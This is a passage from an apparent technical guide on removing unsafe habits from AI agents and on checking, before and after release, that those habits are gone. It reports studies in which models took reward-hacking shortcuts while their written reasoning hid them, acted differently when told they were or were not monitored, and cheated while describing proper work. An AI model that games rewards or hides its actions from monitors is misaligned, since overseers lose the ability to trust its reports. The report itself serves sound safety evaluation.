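Guo and colleagues recommend basing rewards on more than task completion, for example on whether the agent avoided manipulative designs and did what the user intended. It is hard to identify which steps to reward or penalise. For *CUADebug* (2026), six trained researchers reviewed failed runs to find the earliest mistake that caused each failure, rather than the symptom at the end. They needed the screenshots, the agent's reasoning and the record of its actions. Careless runs are even harder to find this way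 because many succeed, so nobody has a reason to review them.

Planting the hazard avoids much of this work. In SusBench, the code that adds a deceptive design to a page also detects whether the agent falls for it, so it could supply a penalty automatically during training. Guo and colleagues say that designing and checking one high-quality example can take about 30 minutes. At that rate, 123 designs would take a little over 60 hours. The developer should include harmless boxes that the agent has to accept, so that it doesn't learn to refuse every box, and keep some designs out of training to test whether the agent also avoids ones it hasn't seen.

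A modest penalty works only if the agent has another way to finish the task. In the earlier example, the agent could change who had access to the file. When a real restriction leaves no permitted way to finish, a workaround with a penalty of 0.30 would still earn an average reward of 0.60, while stopping would earn 0. The developer then has to raise the penalty above 0.90 or reward the agent for stopping when it should.

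### Asking before acting

An agent can also ask the user to confirm purchases, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo. This protects users even if training has not removed the habit. In Tang and colleagues' tests, Claude Computer Use paused to ask in four of the 16 tasks and Operator in five, including those with harmful defaults and confusing consent questions.

Asking for confirmation protects users only if they refuse unsafe requests. OpenAI's agent often asked for confirmation in SusBench too, but the researchers had set up a language model to approve every request. The agent avoided 64% of the traps, about the same as the other agents. A busy user who approves everything would offer no more protection than the language model did, and people already click past many browser warnings.

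Tang and colleagues also had their participants supervise recordings of Operator, which they could stop if they disagreed with what the agent was doing. Compared with working alone, people avoided the manipulative design more often in ten of the 16 cases, equally often in four and less often in two. The avoidance rate rose from 33% to 80% for harmful defaults, but fell from 40% to 25% for a page that falsely implied users had to register. With about 11 people in each comparison, the smaller differences could be chance. Supervisors also reported noticing fewer manipulative designs, and some looked only at the item the agent had chosen. An agent that asks rarely, and explains what it can't undo, probably gets more careful answers than one that asks at every step.

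Some actions are dangerous enough to block without asking a person first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. When the classifier flags a harmless action by mistake, a legitimate task ends too. Blocking also doesn't change the agent's tendency to attempt such actions.

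### Demonstrating how to stop

Agents trained on completed tasks need examples in which a person reads a warning, decides not to continue and asks for help. The recording format has to allow for this. AgentNet's actions include waiting and ending a task as a success or a failure, but not asking the user a question. A developer would have to add that action and record people using it.

The effect of demonstrations alone won't last if the reward treats every stop as a failure. Suppose demonstrations raise the chance that the agent stops at a restriction to 90%, which leaves the workaround with odds of one to nine. Training with the same reward as before still multiplies those odds by 66 million, so the agent almost never stops. The developer therefore has to reward correct stops as well.

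If an agent always earns half credit for stopping, it gains by abandoning any task that it expects to complete less than half the time. The developer can avoid this by building pairs of tasks that look alike, one with a real restriction and one without, and giving credit for stopping only in the task with the restriction.

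## Checking that a habit is gone

An agent that once rolled through 60% of stop signs may stop at every sign in its training simulator but still roll through some on the road. To check whether the habit is gone, the developer has to test the agent on the same situations before, during and after reward training, then on kinds of situations that training never covered, and finally under time pressure and with no apparent supervision.

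### Testing the same situations throughout training

Before reward training starts, the developer sets aside a fixed collection of situations and never trains on them. The developer runs the reference policy on all of them to measure the habit's starting rate, then runs the agent on them at intervals during training and again at the end, with the same checker and settings.

Testing the reference policy and the final policy in the same situations allows them to be compared scene by scene. Suppose the reference policy rolls through the junction in 600 of 1,000 scenes and the final policy does so in 10. The overall rate has fallen from 60% to 1%, but if all 10 scenes are among the 20 with snow, the agent still rolls through half the snowy junctions. The comparison also shows any scene where the agent used to stop and now rolls through.

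Tests during training can catch a habit that fades and then returns, and they provide the early measurements needed for some forecasts. The developer has to run the final test on the exact version it plans to release, since a few hundred more training updates can change the result.

Testers should run the agent as it will run in use, and also record the probability it gives to the unsafe action. A car that always takes its most probable action could stop at all 1,000 stop signs in a test while still giving a 45% probability to rolling through each one.

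### Why success in training can mislead

Suppose one policy stops at every sign and another stops only in scenes that look like the simulator. Both earn the same reward in the simulator, so training on that reward does not favor the policy that always stops.

Barzdukas and colleagues built language models to show how badly this can turn out. They made two copies of each of 375 multiple-choice questions, one starting with "Distribution: A" and the other with "Distribution: B". They then wrote answers to every copy from two characters, Alice and Bob, who each start by giving their name. Alice answers correctly when the marker is A and refuses when it is B, while Bob does the reverse. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma 3 1B, on the resulting 1,500 examples until it answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

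Next they trained it by reward on 480 questions marked A. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, but the model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions marked A and fell from 40% to zero on identical questions marked B. Training on B instead had the opposite effect. The original model had scored 65%, so the trained model had kept most of its ability to answer and was refusing the B questions because Alice refuses.

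If the model answers as Alice with probability *w*, and each character answers a fraction *a* of its own questions correctly, accuracy is *wa* on A and (1 − *w*)*a* on B. These add up to *a*, so accuracy on B falls by as much as accuracy on A rises. In preliminary runs that sampled answers by probability, accuracy on A rose from 30% to 60%, as this predicts. The main tests always took the most probable answer, which exaggerated small initial differences between the characters.

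The result also held in larger models and with less artificial cues.

| Version | Questions used in reward training | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, A and B markers | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, A and B markers | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, no markers, two different question collections | 17% → 34% | 36.5% → 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, A and B markers, with policies that reason in English or Chinese instead of giving a name | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

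The version with two reasoning languages included a KL penalty, which didn't prevent the collapse. The penalty's weight was 0.04, while the better policy received nearly a full point more reward, so the odds rule predicts that training would select that policy almost completely.

All these figures come from questions the model had not seen in training. A developer whose final test used held-back questions marked A would have seen 63% and concluded that training had worked.

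Barzdukas and colleagues built the refusals into their models, so their experiments show that reward training can have this effect, but not how often it does. The models and questions were also simple, and the researchers had trouble removing several of the artificial features at once. Ordinary human data also contains behaviour that depends on a cue. For example, many drivers take more care when they can see a police car. But such data may not produce such a complete failure.

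A developer should therefore hold back whole kinds of situation for testing, such as a country, a type of weather or a second simulator, as well as random scenes from the training simulator. Changing one feature at a time in otherwise identical scenes also helps. If the agent stops in the training simulator but rolls through when only the graphics style changes, it has learned to stop only in that simulator.

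### Time pressure and missing supervision

People skip checks when they are in a hurry, and an agent that copied them may do the same. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, made travel-planning tasks harder without asking the agents to break any rule. They either extended the tasks to more than 50 steps, compared with 10 to 20 in standard tests, or made the agents' tools return occasional errors and partial results. Agents followed the rules less often after either change, and compliance fell more for explicit requirements, such as a budget, than for common-sense ones. Some of this could be ordinary failure on a harder task, so a tester also needs to check whether the agent skips safety steps more often than other steps.

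In other tests, Jiang and Tang set a goal that conflicted with a rule, such as meeting a deadline that required flying when flying was banned. An agent should refuse such a task. A more useful test for an inherited habit leaves enough time for the safe action but makes it inconvenient. A tester could ask a computer-use agent to share a report with a colleague, first without a deadline and then with two minutes left. If the agent clicks past an access warning in 1% of runs without the deadline and 15% with it, training has suppressed the habit only when there is no hurry.

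*PropensityBench* (2025) breaks time pressure into components, including how close the deadline is and what happens if the agent misses it, so a tester can vary each one. A driving policy can respond to a deadline only if its inputs include one. If they don't, the tester can create time pressure by placing another car close behind the policy's car at the stop line.

Agents may also behave differently when they appear to be unsupervised. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) compares four instructions to language models, which can serve as a template:

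- University researchers are monitoring the session.
- Someone is monitoring it, with no mention of a university.
- Nobody is monitoring it.
- Researchers are the intended audience, but nobody is monitoring it.

Testers should add a version of the test that doesn't mention monitoring at all. As *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out, a person told that nobody is watching may doubt it, which is different from never having thought about being watched. Most real tasks don't mention monitoring.

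A model may still recognise a test from other clues. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading models can distinguish artificial tests from real use. Some tests should therefore copy real sessions exactly, including the untidy files and irrelevant messages.

### Counting unsafe acts instead of finished tasks

In all these tests, the developer should count unsafe acts separately from task success. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) recommends this because an agent can complete a task and still share data with people who shouldn't have it.

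*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. Twelve models attempted 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group or replying to a clinic. They worked through five harnesses, which are programs that let a model read files and take actions. An AI judge graded 90 of the tasks against separate lists of correctness and safety criteria.

Of the 53,100 runs, 26,151 met every correctness criterion, but 2,589 of those (9.9%) broke a safety requirement. In the clinic task, for example, the agent can use a private calendar entry to choose an appointment but must not reveal the entry in its reply. An agent that revealed it would still pass a test that checked only the appointment time.

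| Model | Runs that met every criterion | Share of correct runs that broke a safety requirement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 20.7% |

Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro broke safety requirements equally often in their correct runs, although Fable completed far more tasks. The comparison is rough because a weaker model's correct runs probably come from easier tasks, and some tasks had no safety criteria.

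The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, also made mistakes. When it graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail. Human graders agreed with only 10 of 17 safety failures it had reported, but they also disagreed with 3 of 84 safety passes. Across the benchmark, the judge failed 6% of individual safety checks. If its error rates were the same throughout, the true figure would be

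0.06 × 10/17 + 0.94 × 3/84 ≈ 7%.

The false alarms and the misses would roughly cancel out, although three misses are too few to be sure.

Some of the failures also reflect incomplete work. In one task, 79.5% of submissions failed a requirement to keep a child's school pickup covered, but an answer also failed if it never mentioned the pickup. When testing for a habit, it is better to record whether the agent acted unsafely, acted safely, or never reached the choice. Otherwise, a car that gets stuck before the stop line could count as safe.

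### Habits that go unmentioned

Language-model agents usually write out their reasoning before they act, so a developer might search that text for signs of a habit. The search can give a false result if training has changed what the agent writes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally exposed the model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts.

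According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language about such shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the course of training. Meanwhile, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.

If those features tracked the number of shortcuts exactly, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Anyone who judged the model by its language would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

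In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning from the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any production model.

A KL penalty may have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with this penalty learned to cheat while their reasoning described solving the problem properly, possibly because the penalty covers the reasoning as well as the answer. If the reference policy rarely wrote about cheating, describing it openly would reduce the reward.

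The checker should judge what the agent did, using the files it changed, the buttons it clicked or the car's speed at the line. The agent's reasoning can still help explain any violation the checker finds.

### How many trials a rare habit needs

A developer who finds no violations still has to work out how common the habit could be. As with a random sample of demonstrations, finding no violations in *n* independent trials gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a violation. If one violation turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and showing the same thing takes about 47,000 trials.

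Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. At that rate, a million cars that each pass ten stop signs a day would together roll through 1,000 of them. Before testing, the developer should decide what rate is acceptable, based on how often the situation occurs and how much harm each act could do.

The 3/n formula requires independent trials, and repeated runs of the same scene aren't independent. Suppose a tester runs 300 scenes 100 times each and sees no rolls. If the agent rolls only in certain scenes, n is 300 rather than 30,000, and the tester can conclude only that fewer than about 1% of scenes cause a roll. If the simulator and the agent are both deterministic, the other 99 runs of each scene add no information.

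Koc and colleagues allowed for this in ShellBench, where ten of the 362 safety criteria accounted for 39% of the failures. The share of runs that broke a safety requirement was 11.1 percentage points higher for Gemini 4 Carbon than for GPT-6 Astra, with a 95% interval of 6.4 to 16.1 points. They calculated the interval by resampling whole tasks. Treating each model's 4,500 runs as independent would have given an interval of about 9.6 to 12.6 points, less than a third as wide. For this comparison, 4,500 runs gave about as much precision as roughly 400 independent ones.

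Testing mostly ordinary scenes is also inefficient if the habit appears mainly in risky ones. The tester can include more of the risky scenes and then weight each kind by its share of real use:

overall rate = sum of (share of real use × violation rate in tests).

Suppose parked vehicles block the view of the side road at 1% of real stop signs. The tester runs 10,000 different scenes with a blocked view and 10,000 with a clear one, and finds 300 rolls in the blocked scenes and none in the clear ones. The raw rate is 1.5%, but the weighted rate is 0.01 × 3% + 0.99 × 0 = 0.03%. An unweighted sample of 20,000 scenes would include only about 200 blocked views and perhaps six rolls, so its estimate would be much less certain.

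Finding no rolls in 10,000 clear scenes still leaves room for a rate of up to 0.03% in such scenes, so the overall rate could be about 0.06%. The result also depends on the 1% figure, which should come from driving logs. If 2% of real junctions had a blocked view, their contribution to the overall rate would double. The developer should also report the 3% rate for blocked views, because a roll is most dangerous at those junctions.

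### Before and after release

A developer can use this checklist before releasing an agent.

| Check | Result needed for release |
|---|---|
| Fixed situations before, during and after reward training | The rate falls and stays low in every kind of situation |
| Kinds of situation that training never covered | The rate is about as low as in the fixed situations |
| Time pressure, and different statements about supervision | The rate doesn't clearly rise under any of them |
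| Enough independent situations | The upper bound is below the limit set before testing |
| Weighted overall rate and separate rates for risky situations | Each is below its own limit |
| Unsafe acts in successful runs | The checker counts them even when the agent finishes the task |
| Unsafe acts that the written reasoning doesn't mention | The checker finds them from the agent's actions |
| Harmless look-alike situations | The agent doesn't stop where it has priority or refuse boxes it should accept |

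After release, the developer should run the same checker on logs from real use. If the tests put the rate below 1 in 10,000, the first 10,000 logged stop signs should include at most one rolling stop on average. At exactly that rate, the chance of four or more is about 2%, so four would be a strong sign that the tests missed something. If all four happened at the same junction, something about that junction is probably the cause, and the developer could confirm this by testing the agent in a few simulated copies of it.

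Other signs that the agent needs retraining are:

- It acts unsafely in a kind of situation that the tests left out.
- It acts unsafely more often when users are in a hurry or nobody is supervising it.
- Complaints or near misses reveal a habit that no rule covers.

A new region, camera or harness calls for another round of tests even if nothing has gone wrong.

Retraining on the reported failures alone may fix only those failures. In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues marked questions with years from 2024 to 2027 and built a model from policies that each answered questions up to a certain year and refused later ones. Reward training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions improved the answers for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero. The researchers had built in that result, because none of the policies answered 2027 questions. A developer who retrains a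 car on one junction after each complaint could have a similar problem at the next junction. Retraining should cover many examples of the same kind of situation, and developers should replace any test scenes used in it with new ones before testing the agent again.
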